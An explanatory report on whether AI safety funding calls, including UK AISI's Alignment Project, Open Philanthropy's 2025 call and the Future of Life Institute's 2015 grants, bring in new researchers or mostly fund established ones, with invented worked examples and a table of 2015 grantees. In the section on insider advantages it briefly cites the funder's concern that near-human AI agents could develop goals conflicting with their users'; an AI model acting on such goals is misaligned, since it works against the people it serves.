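# Whether AI safety funding calls bring in new researchers or fund those already in the field

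## How AI safety funding calls work and who counts as a newcomer

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. A large part of the field is alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines this as work on building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

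Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies all pay outside researchers to do AI safety research. One way is through a targeted call, or request for proposals (RFP), in which the funder publicly invites proposals on research areas it has listed. Two recent examples are the Alignment Project, which UK AISI opened in July 2025 with a coalition of other funders, and the technical safety call that Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran earlier that year.

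Funders often say they want new people. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged applications from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. The entry for *The Alignment Project* on the British government's grants website made a similar appeal to researchers in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". It is hard to establish whether such people then apply and whether they get any of the money, partly because "new" has several reasonable meanings that give very different answers.

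### The stages of a call

A funding call starts with a list of research areas. Open Philanthropy's had 21, in five clusters, ranging from ways of tricking a language model into misbehaving to theoretical work on why models generalize as they do. Staff starred the topics they most wanted, put a dagger on those where they would set a high bar, and admitted that the list leaned toward areas their own evaluators knew. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI instead wrote its priorities as questions for particular disciplines and told readers to skip to their own, so an economist can start from a problem in economics without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety. Both funders said they would also consider good proposals on other topics.

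Applicants next submit an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to write a full one. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and promised a reply within about two weeks. The form in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* is longer, allowing up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. It also asks for the team's five most relevant earlier research outputs. Applicants confirm that their organization is eligible before filling it in.

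The funder then draws up a shortlist. UK AISI judged each EOI on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the results would be of practical use) and the team's capacity to deliver, including its track record. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass on all five, and applicants who failed got no individual feedback. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a later version of its call, mentions a "revise and resubmit" reply, between acceptance and rejection, and a submission form that stayed open for three months after the deadline, mainly for people who had received that reply.

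Shortlisted applicants write a full proposal with a research plan and a detailed budget. In the Alignment Project, UK AISI gave each of them a "research sponsor", an expert who helped refine the plan over three or four weeks but did not sit on the panel that judged it. Open Philanthropy asked applicants with small requests for some extra written information and a short video call, and kept longer discussions for large requests.

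An award is a signed agreement with conditions. UK AISI, for example, pays monthly in arrears against milestones and expects a final report. Award sizes can vary widely within one call. The Alignment Project advertised £50,000 to £1 million per project, and Open Philanthropy advertised $50,000 to $5 million. This range matters when counting newcomers, because a funder could give them half of its awards while most of its money goes to researchers already in the field.

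Not every call has all these steps. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* estimates that the first application takes under an hour for someone who already has a project idea. That call, open until 23 October 2026, covers what "middle powers" (countries other than the United States and China) can do about advanced AI. Some companies give resources instead of cash. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker service for safety research on models whose weights are public, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists suggested directions, much as a larger funder would. Other calls are for fellowships, in which the funder pays for a person's time for some months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one with listed priority areas, a stipend, computing support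 and mentoring. OpenAI opened it to social scientists as well as computer scientists and required no particular academic credentials.

The calls on offer also change over time. UK AISI at first expected to reopen the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026. It now considers a similar programme unlikely that year, according to the notice on its page *The Alignment Project*, but it expects to run other academic grants.

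### Who counts as new

A newcomer is a researcher who had published no AI safety work before the call. A mainstream academic is a university researcher in computer science or machine learning whose main work has not been AI safety. An outside-discipline researcher works in a field other than computer science, such as economics, mathematics or cognitive science. A repeat grantee is a person or group that had already received an AI safety grant from any funder.

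These categories describe different things about a person, so they overlap and can't divide an applicant pool (everyone who applied, funded or not) into separate groups. A machine learning professor who once wrote a single safety paper is still a mainstream academic, but no longer a newcomer. A philosopher who has written about AI risk for twenty years belongs to an outside discipline but is not a newcomer either. Someone can be both a newcomer and a repeat grantee if their first grant paid for a year of study that has not yet led to a publication.

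Senior researchers can also be newcomers to AI safety. Dirk Bergemann, who holds a named chair in economics at Yale, was among the first people to win funding from the Alignment Project. He and Stephen Morris, an economist at MIT, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. UK AISI gave their chairs and project in its announcement but did not say whether they had published on AI safety before, so readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether the two are newcomers in the strict sense.

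The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has an official version of this distinction for medical research. Its *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies* defines a "new investigator" as someone who has not yet won a substantial NIH research grant. An "early stage investigator" must also be within ten years of a final degree or the end of clinical training. NIH (2026) lists new investigators who are past that ten-year limit separately in its statistics. It also breaks down applications and awards by career stage, which shows that a funder can publish such figures.

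NIH's test for new investigators is based on past grants, not papers, which makes it easy to automate. NIDDK's *New & Early Stage Investigators*, from the NIH institute for diabetes and kidney disease, describes software that assigns the status from each applicant's award history, so nobody has to read anything to determine it. But the test only covers grants in the funder's own records. An AI safety funder that copied it would classify a researcher as new even if they had spent five years on grants from other funders.

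A test based on papers has a different weakness, since it depends on what counts as an AI safety paper. OpenAI's fellowship lists robustness and privacy-preserving methods among its priorities, and Open Philanthropy's list includes jailbreaks, unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model) and several kinds of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Academics can work on any of these without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. Many of them would count as newcomers under a narrow definition of the field but not under a broad one. No definition is obviously correct, so a figure for the share of newcomers means little unless it is published with the definition used.

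Counts of applications and awards can also mislead. UK AISI and Open Philanthropy both let people submit several expressions of interest, so applications outnumber applicants by an unknown margin. If an established safety researcher leads a project with three newcomers, the award counts as funding an insider when only the lead is counted, but as bringing in three new people when the whole team is.

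### Applying, winning and changing course

Even if everyone agreed on who counts as a newcomer, asking whether calls bring in new researchers would still involve three questions that people often confuse: who applied, who won money, and whose work changed as a result.

The applicant pool is the weakest evidence of the three, because applying takes so little effort or commitment. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to measure demand, asked people to have a low bar for sending an expression of interest, and said it was fine to send one without being sure of accepting the grant. That is sensible for measuring demand, but it means a pool full of people new to the field shows curiosity, or perhaps a need for money, more than an intention to change fields.

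The share of newcomers among grantees can differ considerably from their share among applicants, so one can't stand in for the other. In an example from outside AI, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that in fiscal year 2000 it funded 24% of the 12,320 proposals from new principal investigators (the researchers who lead a project) and 40% of those from previous grantees. This gap doesn't show that reviewers were unfair to newcomers. Previous grantees had already been selected once and had practice writing proposals, so one would expect them to do better.

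The last question concerns additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. For its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme of smaller grants, UK AISI's *Grants* requires proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants make this claim about themselves, when they have the most reason to make it. Nobody can directly observe what a funded researcher would have done without the grant, so a new name on a grant does not show that the work is additional. The researcher may already have been on their way into the field, or may be relabeling, that is, describing a project already under way in the words of the call. Some funders are also content to speed up existing work. Thinking Machines addressed its invitation to people already working on a safety project that more credits could accelerate.

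### An invented call with 100 applicants

In an invented example, a funder receives applications from 100 people. Fifty are computer scientists with no safety papers, and 20 are from other disciplines and also have none. The other 30 are computer scientists who have published safety work. Eighteen of those 30 have held a safety grant before, and no other applicant has.

The share of the 100 who count as new depends on the definition, so a press officer and a critic could cite different figures from the same data and both be accurate. If new means having had no earlier safety grant, the share is 82%, which excludes only the 18. It is 70% if new means having no earlier safety paper, and 20% if it means coming from another discipline.

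Now the funder makes 20 awards, 12 to the 30 people with earlier safety work and 8 to the 70 without. On the paper test, newcomers are 70% of the pool and 40% of the awards. Their success rate is 8 in 70, or about 11%, against 12 in 30, or 40%, for the others. The link between the two shares is simple:

newcomer share of awards = newcomer share of pool × (newcomer success rate ÷ overall success rate)

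which here is 70% × (11.4% ÷ 20%) = 40%. A funder that publishes only its totals, 100 applications and 20 awards, has published the overall success rate and nothing else in the formula.

Knowing that 12 winners had earlier safety work and 8 did not is not enough to tell how many count as newcomers under the other tests. Any number of the 12, from none to all, could have held grants before, and any number of the 8 could come from outside disciplines.

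| Test for "new" | Applicants who pass | Share of the pool | Share of the 20 awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier safety grant | 82 | 82% | between 40% and 100% |
| No earlier safety paper | 70 | 70% | 40% |
| Field other than computer science | 20 | 20% | between 0% and 40% |

Finally, suppose half of the 8 funded newcomers would have done the same work anyway, with other money or on their ordinary salaries. Then only 4 of the 20 awards, or 20%, produced new work by new people. That 20% is the most direct measure of whether the call brought anyone into the field, and it is less than a third of newcomers' 70% share of the pool.

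The 12 established researchers may also have done work they could not have done without the grant, so the 20% does not measure the effect of the whole call. If 9 of them did, then 13 of the 20 awards, or 65%, would have paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, and most of that work would have come from people already in the field.

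## Three views of who responds to the calls

Real funders rarely publish figures as complete as those in that invented call, so people can disagree about what calls achieve. Optimists think calls draw newcomers into AI safety. Skeptics suspect that most of the money goes to researchers who were already in the field. A more cynical view is that calls do attract new applicants, but that most of them relabel existing projects as AI safety. Each view could be true of different grants within one call, so the disagreement is mostly about proportions.

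### Calls draw newcomers

Funders believe, or at least hope, that their calls bring in new researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people aligned and safe. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI required no experience of alignment work and was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". It reasoned that the field was young and still had many tractable problems, so good researchers who were new to it could still contribute.

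That only works if people outside the field have skills that transfer. Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, named the skills he was looking for in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), a post on a chat forum for users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He wanted more experts in complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires), other areas of theory and software verification to work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". He suggested that verification experts could harden the software on which safety depends or formalize mathematical results about it. The first reply asked why complexity theory was relevant, so even a well-chosen audience may need the connection explained. Irving answered with links to the research agenda.

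The choice of topics can also help newcomers. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Established safety researchers have less of a head start on topics they have neglected. On the fund's website, UK AISI calls expanding the field "a shared international priority".

The view also depends on calls leading curious researchers to start safety work. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy gave readers new to safety a separate reading order, with the scenarios that worried it first and the list of topics second. It offered start-up money for new academic labs and pointed individuals who wanted to change careers to another of its programmes. It also said it had seen "many researchers switch into safety research" over the previous few years, but it did not say how many had switched or how many had done so because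 of a grant.

The strongest testimony comes from inside the same organization. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) wrote that he spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people and steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. A fellow grantmaker credited him with backing dozens of projects, and commented that many of the researchers "wouldn't have worked on AI safety otherwise". The optimistic view depends on this claim, and the colleague could see the applications. But the colleague gave no count, and was commenting on a recruitment post for their own team. Some of these researchers may also have applied because Mendel approached them personally, rather than because of the public call.

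People may also be entering the field regardless of funding calls. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. With interest growing at that rate, a call could be filled by newcomers who would have entered the field without it.

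### Calls mostly fund people already in the field

Critics often complain that AI safety funding in general goes to established names. A full published argument that open calls also favor them is hard to find, but people have defended most of its premises separately.

The argument starts with who hears about a call and how ready they are to apply. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and often have friends and partners in each other's offices. They could easily learn what a funder wants before the call comes out. Nobody seems to have measured this advantage, but it would matter most when time is short. *The Alignment Project* gave applicants six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. That is plenty of time for a group with a project waiting for money, but an economist who has just heard of alignment might struggle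 to find collaborators and apply by the deadline.

Insiders should also find it easier to write a proposal that fits. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their work to its two motivating concerns: that AI agents near human level might develop goals that conflict with their users' goals, and that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far more capable than people. Established safety researchers have argued about these scenarios for years, while a newcomer has to learn them from the call.

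Strangers are also harder to judge. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew. He was choosing colleagues rather than awarding grants, but the tasks are similar. A commenter on *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted assessment criteria that included an applicant's references and the strength of past collaborators' endorsements. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many AI safety donors have ties to it.) A recommendation from someone the evaluator knows will probably count for more than one from a stranger, even if the evaluator tries to be fair.

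FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away. According to its *Grantmaking*, it had so little capacity to evaluate applications that it considered only researchers "nominated by experts with a strong track record". It planned to open public calls later.

Coefficient Giving has been short of evaluators too. Mendel expected his team to make more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025 with three grant investigators, or about $47 million each. With that workload, making a large grant to a familiar organization uses an evaluator's time efficiently, and Mendel listed scaling up groups such as Redwood and Apollo, two safety research nonprofits, as part of the team's work. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said the team was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start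 when it looked for opportunities it was missing. If few projects are ready, people who already have one are at an advantage.

These premises make the skeptical view plausible, but most of them concern grantmaking in general, and a public call is partly an attempt to get around them. Relying on personal networks also doesn't always exclude universities. The four grants on FAR.AI's page all went to university researchers, at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. The three projects UK AISI chose to illustrate its first 60 awards support different views. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio was already prominent in AI safety, and UK AISI lists him among the advisers who guide the fund's research focus, although it says expert reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals. The other two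 projects come from economists and physicists. Three hand-picked examples can't show whether newcomers or established researchers received more of the awards.

### Calls draw new names but little new work

Changing subject is hard for scientists, as the economist Kyle Myers found in biomedical research. It can mean learning a new literature and setting aside half-finished work, whereas relabeling a current project may take an afternoon. A researcher who needs money and could do either has an obvious reason to relabel.

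Researchers can relabel a project as AI safety only if the field is defined loosely enough to include it. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of AI safety benchmarks, calls the field "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". Scores on many of the benchmarks rose with a model's general ability and the amount of computing used to train it, so a developer could present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety. The analysis covers results, not grant applications, but someone reading a proposal has the same trouble telling which work counts as safety research.

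*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on the inner workings of language models, comes closest to documenting a case of relabeling. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, began publishing studies of this kind in about 2016. In 2020 Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a different line of work, on image models. When the movement that formed around his term turned to language models, it largely continued the NLP researchers' methods. But it had its own forums, many members who worried about existential risk, and millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism. Many of the NLP researchers then began to use the new term for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

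Both of them had published in the older tradition, so they were describing colleagues. Their evidence for the change of label is better than their evidence for the motive, since they point to grant programmes and public remarks, not to proposals from before and after the change. The new label was also fairly accurate, because the two communities were doing similar things. A funder that wanted interpretability research would have got it, but might not have got any beyond what these people would have done anyway.

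Others expected something similar from universities in general. In 2023 a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam predicted, in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, that public interest would bring many more academics and much more money into the field. One commenter, who admitted to "cynical opinions with little data", replied that most of the new money would go to topics academics already knew how to publish on. These included stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, protecting the privacy of training data, and the sort of hazard analysis engineers do on aircraft. The commenter reasoned that students and their supervisors want papers in established venues, where work does better if it presents a method that demonstrably works or a theory that explains something already observed, and that research on long-term questions about systems that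 don't exist yet offers neither. Open Philanthropy had worried as early as 2017 about research that was safety work in name only.

Relabeling is often hard to distinguish from a real change of direction. In another of the projects that UK AISI featured, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will work with a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method, which aims to make it easier to predict what a model will be like at the end of training. The new project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions. A cynic could call this an existing project relabeled as alignment research. It could equally be what UK AISI hoped for when it invited other disciplines, since a physicist's most useful contribution may well be a tool that safety researchers don't have. Which description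 fits better depends on how much of the work addresses alignment, and that isn't clear from the announcement.

Funders have ways to push back. UK AISI's staff worked with shortlisted applicants on their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to safer AI. A month of these conversations might change what a team plans to do, or it might only teach the team what to write in its application.

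### Whether funding known researchers is a fault

Even if the skeptics are right that most awards go to people the field already knows, this is a failure only if newcomers would have used the money better. People in the field disagree about whether they would have, and much of the disagreement is about who can supervise whom.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the supply of senior researchers as one of academia's big advantages, because safety groups in the effective altruist community were short of people who could train juniors. A commenter objected that senior academics would not necessarily have anything useful to teach about safety, and guessed that the effective altruist groups were doing about 70% of the field's work, weighted by value. Anyone who believes something like that will think that a pound buys more useful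 work when it funds researchers already in those groups.

*The role of academia in AI safety* also accepts that a shortage of experienced mentors may be the main bottleneck, but argues that if the field defined its subproblems more precisely, senior researchers from other fields could try working on them and supervise students as well. UK AISI attempts roughly this with its lists of questions for particular disciplines.

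Senior newcomers still need some help. UK AISI says its alignment team can give grantees an expert researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout the project". Such experts are scarce, and advising newcomers takes time they could spend on their own safety research, though that time may not appear in the grant.

The better choice can depend on whether the experienced researcher could get funding elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced researcher's project is worth 10 units and a newcomer's is worth 6, and that supervising the newcomer takes 1 unit of work away from an experienced colleague. If neither project would happen without the grant, funding the experienced researcher is better, by 10 units to 5. But if the experienced researcher had a 60% chance of getting the money elsewhere, the expected gain from funding them drops to 4, and funding the newcomer is better. (The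 4 is a little low, since the other funder could then spend its money on something else.) A commenter on the Amsterdam student's post reasoned similarly from additionality, arguing that effective altruist donors should generally not pay for work that could probably win an ordinary academic grant.

This calculation leaves out what happens after the grant. A newcomer who stays in the field for twenty years is worth far more than 5, while one who leaves when the money runs out may not be worth the supervision. It also treats projects as independent of each other. Transformer mainly criticizes the field's closeness because research bunches into a few clusters and ideas get too little outside scrutiny. If that is right, the portfolio could be too narrow even if each award to a familiar group is sensible on its own.

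But funding someone with a project already under way can change a great deal. Mendel says Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an ongoing experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel chose the example to recruit grantmakers, so it is presumably one of his best, but a funder that counted only new researchers could miss this kind of effect.

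### What each view predicts

These views lead to different expectations about who applies, who wins and what the winners publish.

| If calls mostly ... | Applicant pool | Award list | Publications before and after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| draw newcomers | Many people with no safety papers, from a range of fields | Newcomers win a substantial share of the money as well as of the awards | No safety papers before; afterwards, papers on new questions, continuing once the money ends |
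| fund people already in the field | Many established safety researchers, or a mixed pool in which they write the strongest proposals | Newcomers' share is well below their share of the pool, and repeat grantees get much of the money | Safety papers before and after, on similar questions |
| draw relabeled projects | Many people with no safety papers, mostly from fields close to the listed topics | Many new names, with projects close to their earlier work | Much the same questions before and after, with safety vocabulary appearing around the time of the call |

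The optimist and the cynic both expect many new names among the applicants, so application figures can't decide between them. The figures can count against the strongest form of the skeptical view, in which hardly anyone outside the field applies. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, which would be surprising if only insiders had responded. Testing the weaker form, in which outsiders apply but don't win funding, requires a breakdown of the awards.

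Publications are the best way to tell redirection from relabeling, but they are easy to misread. Researchers who keep the same methods haven't necessarily relabeled their work. An economist who applies familiar tools from the theory of incentives to AI systems is asking a new question, which is what matters here. Papers that appear within a few months of an award may report work that began before it. A lab's earlier papers also don't show what its grant is for. When *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant* criticized a lab's existing research, a reply objected that the grant hadn't paid for that work.

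Because interest in safety is rising everywhere, it is especially hard to judge whether newcomers would have entered the field without a grant. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out could partly answer this. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 that got through the first stage and the coaching but won no award. If the newcomers behind those 41 proposals publish about as much new safety research over the next few years as the newcomers who won, the grants probably made little difference to who entered the field. If they return to their old subjects while the winners stay, the optimists have a much stronger case.

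## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants and their review

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, ran the first formal call for AI safety research. The call closed in 2015, long enough ago to trace what the grant winners did next. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost and later published its own judgment of how much of the work was new. Both organizations had reasons to want the call to look successful, but together they published an unusual amount of detail about it.

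### The call and its awards

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter, which many leading AI researchers signed, supporting research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research, and FLI offered about $6 million of it in a first call. Applicants for project grants had to send a 300–500 word summary by 1 March, and those FLI invited back had to submit a full proposal by 17 May. The suggested topics ranged from proving that a program meets its specification to liability law, labor market forecasts and summer schools.

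The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to fund work that nobody else would. The call for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes research that would "otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available resources". FLI warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation or a company. In the second round, applicants had to explain how the project fitted into their present research and list all their current and pending funding, so FLI had much of the information it would need to tell a new project from an old one. The public has only summaries and abstracts, which Open Philanthropy described as everything the funders could share.

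Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced that FLI had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, or about one in eight. The applicants had asked for $105 million between them and FLI awarded $7.1 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). (FLI's totals vary a little. Its programme page gives $6.5 million, and the amounts in the award list add up to $6.7 million.)

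Of the 37 lead researchers, 29 were at universities, but not all of them were newcomers. The largest award by far, $1.5 million for a research center on AI policy, went to Nick Bostrom of Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought AI safety to a wide public the year before. He received more than a fifth of the money in the award list. FLI's totals don't separate newcomers from people already in the field, among either applicants or winners.

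Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, partly because it saw the call as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought the review panel had favored neither mainstream academia nor the existing safety field. It also wanted the academics who applied to feel that their time had been well spent.

On the advice of its first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although a full proposal could run to 15 pages. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they had considered withdrawing but stayed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that the withdrawals might help explain why so few of the winning projects were on deep learning, but it did not get to ask the people who had left.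 If it was right, FLI lost some of the mainstream academics whom the call could have brought in.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) appeared about a year and a half after the projects started. Eight grants had gone to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar projects without the call. It also thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead anyway.

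Open Philanthropy thought nine other projects were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and that they probably wouldn't have happened without the call. It considered another four particularly likely to help the field grow, but did not say whether they had depended on the money. These groups may overlap, and they leave out some of the 37 projects, so they can't be converted into percentages.

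The eight grants to effective altruists fit the view that calls mostly fund people already in the field. The nine promising projects are the best evidence that the call also paid for work that would not otherwise exist. But Open Philanthropy did not say that newcomers led these projects, and established safety researchers with no other funding could have led them.

One FLI grant went to a project already in the field and may have kept it going. In 2015 Katja Grace was running AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that FLI's $49,310 would pay for "another year of work". Together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, it was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the website.

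Open Philanthropy reported that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of them had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This shows only how the contribution affected who won money from this call. Some of the eight might have found money elsewhere, and when it made the grant, Open Philanthropy considered it "fairly likely" that some of the winning projects would have done so.

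Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in all these judgments. It mostly avoided naming projects because it didn't want to damage their reputations unfairly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the nine it singled out were new work.

The reviewers weren't independent either. Daniel Dewey, the program officer behind several of the judgments, had helped FLI administer the call. His colleague Howie Lempel had helped design the budgets of some grants, and Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had sat on the call's review panel. FLI staff also read the review before publication. People who have worked on a programme tend to hope it succeeded, so the reviewers' criticisms are probably more reliable than their praise.

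### The concern about safety in name only

The main criticism was of relabeling, where proposals nominally address AI safety but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. Among its lessons, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about such proposals. It did not say whether it meant winners or rejected applicants, or how many of the 37 projects raised this concern. Its statement is good evidence that an informed funder came to take relabeling more seriously, but it doesn't show how common relabeling was.

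The small size of the grants may have contributed to the problem. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. It was surprised by this and planned to find out why. One obvious possible reason is that FLI advised finalists to keep their requests small. FLI also had to pay out its multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for grantees to plan hires. A professor can't move a lab to a new subject with so little money, but can much more easily add it to an existing project.

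One of the 2015 projects, like the Stanford physicists' project that UK AISI featured, is hard to classify. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon won $200,000 to develop faster ways of verifying AI systems that control physical machines such as cars and aircraft. In his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he explained that he would extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already built and used to analyze an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The project therefore continued an existing line of research. But verification was the first computer science topic that FLI had listed, and Platzer proposed to address the new difficulties that AI adds to such systems.

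The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was just as open about continuing existing work. Its researchers won $250,000 to "continue our preliminary efforts" on several problems in the theory of AI alignment. Continuing earlier research suggests relabeling only when that research was about something else, and MIRI's was already about alignment.

### Why papers and workshops don't count newcomers

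FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organized or taken part in. Open Philanthropy cited these figures as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the benefits were and thought its own money had probably added relatively little to them.

The figures can't show how many people entered the field, since one productive researcher can write several papers and attend a dozen workshops. Five of the 43 entries in the Future of Life Institute's publication list have lead authors at MIRI, which was already working on alignment before the call. The list also includes several working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before FLI made any awards, so the description "peer-reviewed" doesn't fit every entry.

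A count also gives every paper the same weight. One entry, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets up a formal game in which a machine has to learn what a person wants while helping them get it. It closely matches the project for which Stuart Russell of Berkeley won his grant. Another entry, which Russell co-wrote, is about simplifying the search a computer does when it plans ahead, a standard problem in making AI more capable. Both may have been good uses of his group's time, but only the first is obviously about safety.

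Workshops raise a different problem, because some grantees used them to recruit people who had not applied. Wendell Wallach of Yale won $180,000 for a series of meetings with the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Twenty-five people attended the first in April 2016. The organizers then invited mainly scientists to a second, including some who had never considered how to make AI systems beneficial and trustworthy. They hoped these scientists would take it up "as a serious research agenda". Even if Wallach counts as an insider, his grant could have brought in newcomers. Their names wouldn't appear in FLI's award list, and we can't tell from a count of workshops whether any of them changed the direction of their research.

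The call may have influenced other funders too. The National Science Foundation contacted Russell when it was preparing its own call, and he argued for including language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that FLI's open letter was part of the reason for the contact, but wasn't sure whether the grants were. The open letter, Musk's donation and the call all came within a few weeks, so their effects are very hard to separate.

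### Some of the grantees later on

Tracking individual researchers takes longer than counting papers, but it shows more directly whether anyone stayed in the field. One simple way to choose whom to track is to take the lead researcher of every research project that won at least $200,000. This gives 13 people, who together received about 63% of the money for research projects. It leaves out Bostrom's center and the conference and education grants. It also favors researchers whom reviewers trusted with larger sums, so the 13 are only examples and can't represent all 37.

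Two later documents allow a quick check on the 2015 grants. The first is Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, which lists the ten winners of FLI's second round. That round, held in 2018, was only for work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a very wide range of tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams competed for $2 million. The second document is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a large international review of evidence on AI risks with more than 90 named contributors.

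| Lead researcher in 2015 | Grant | Subject of the project | FLI grant in 2018 | Named in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Aligning machines with human values | No | Yes |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | $275,000 | Safety and ethics in collective decisions | No | No |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting failures in AI systems | No | No |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Reliable reasoning with probabilities | Yes | No |
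| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence | No | No |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring human values from behavior | Yes | No |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | $200,000 | Building ethics into AI | No | Yes |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Detecting and explaining anomalies | No | Yes |
| David Parkes, Harvard | $200,000 | Incentives in systems of many AIs | No | No |
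| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Verifying AI in physical systems | No | No |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Explaining AI decisions | No | No |
| Daniel Weld, Washington | $200,000 | Ethical limits on automated planning | No | No |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | $200,000 | AI threats to the financial system | No | No |

At least three of the 13 therefore contributed to a publication on AI safety in 2026. The true number could be much higher, because researchers with a "no" in the last column did not work on that particular report but may still be in the field and publishing on AI safety.

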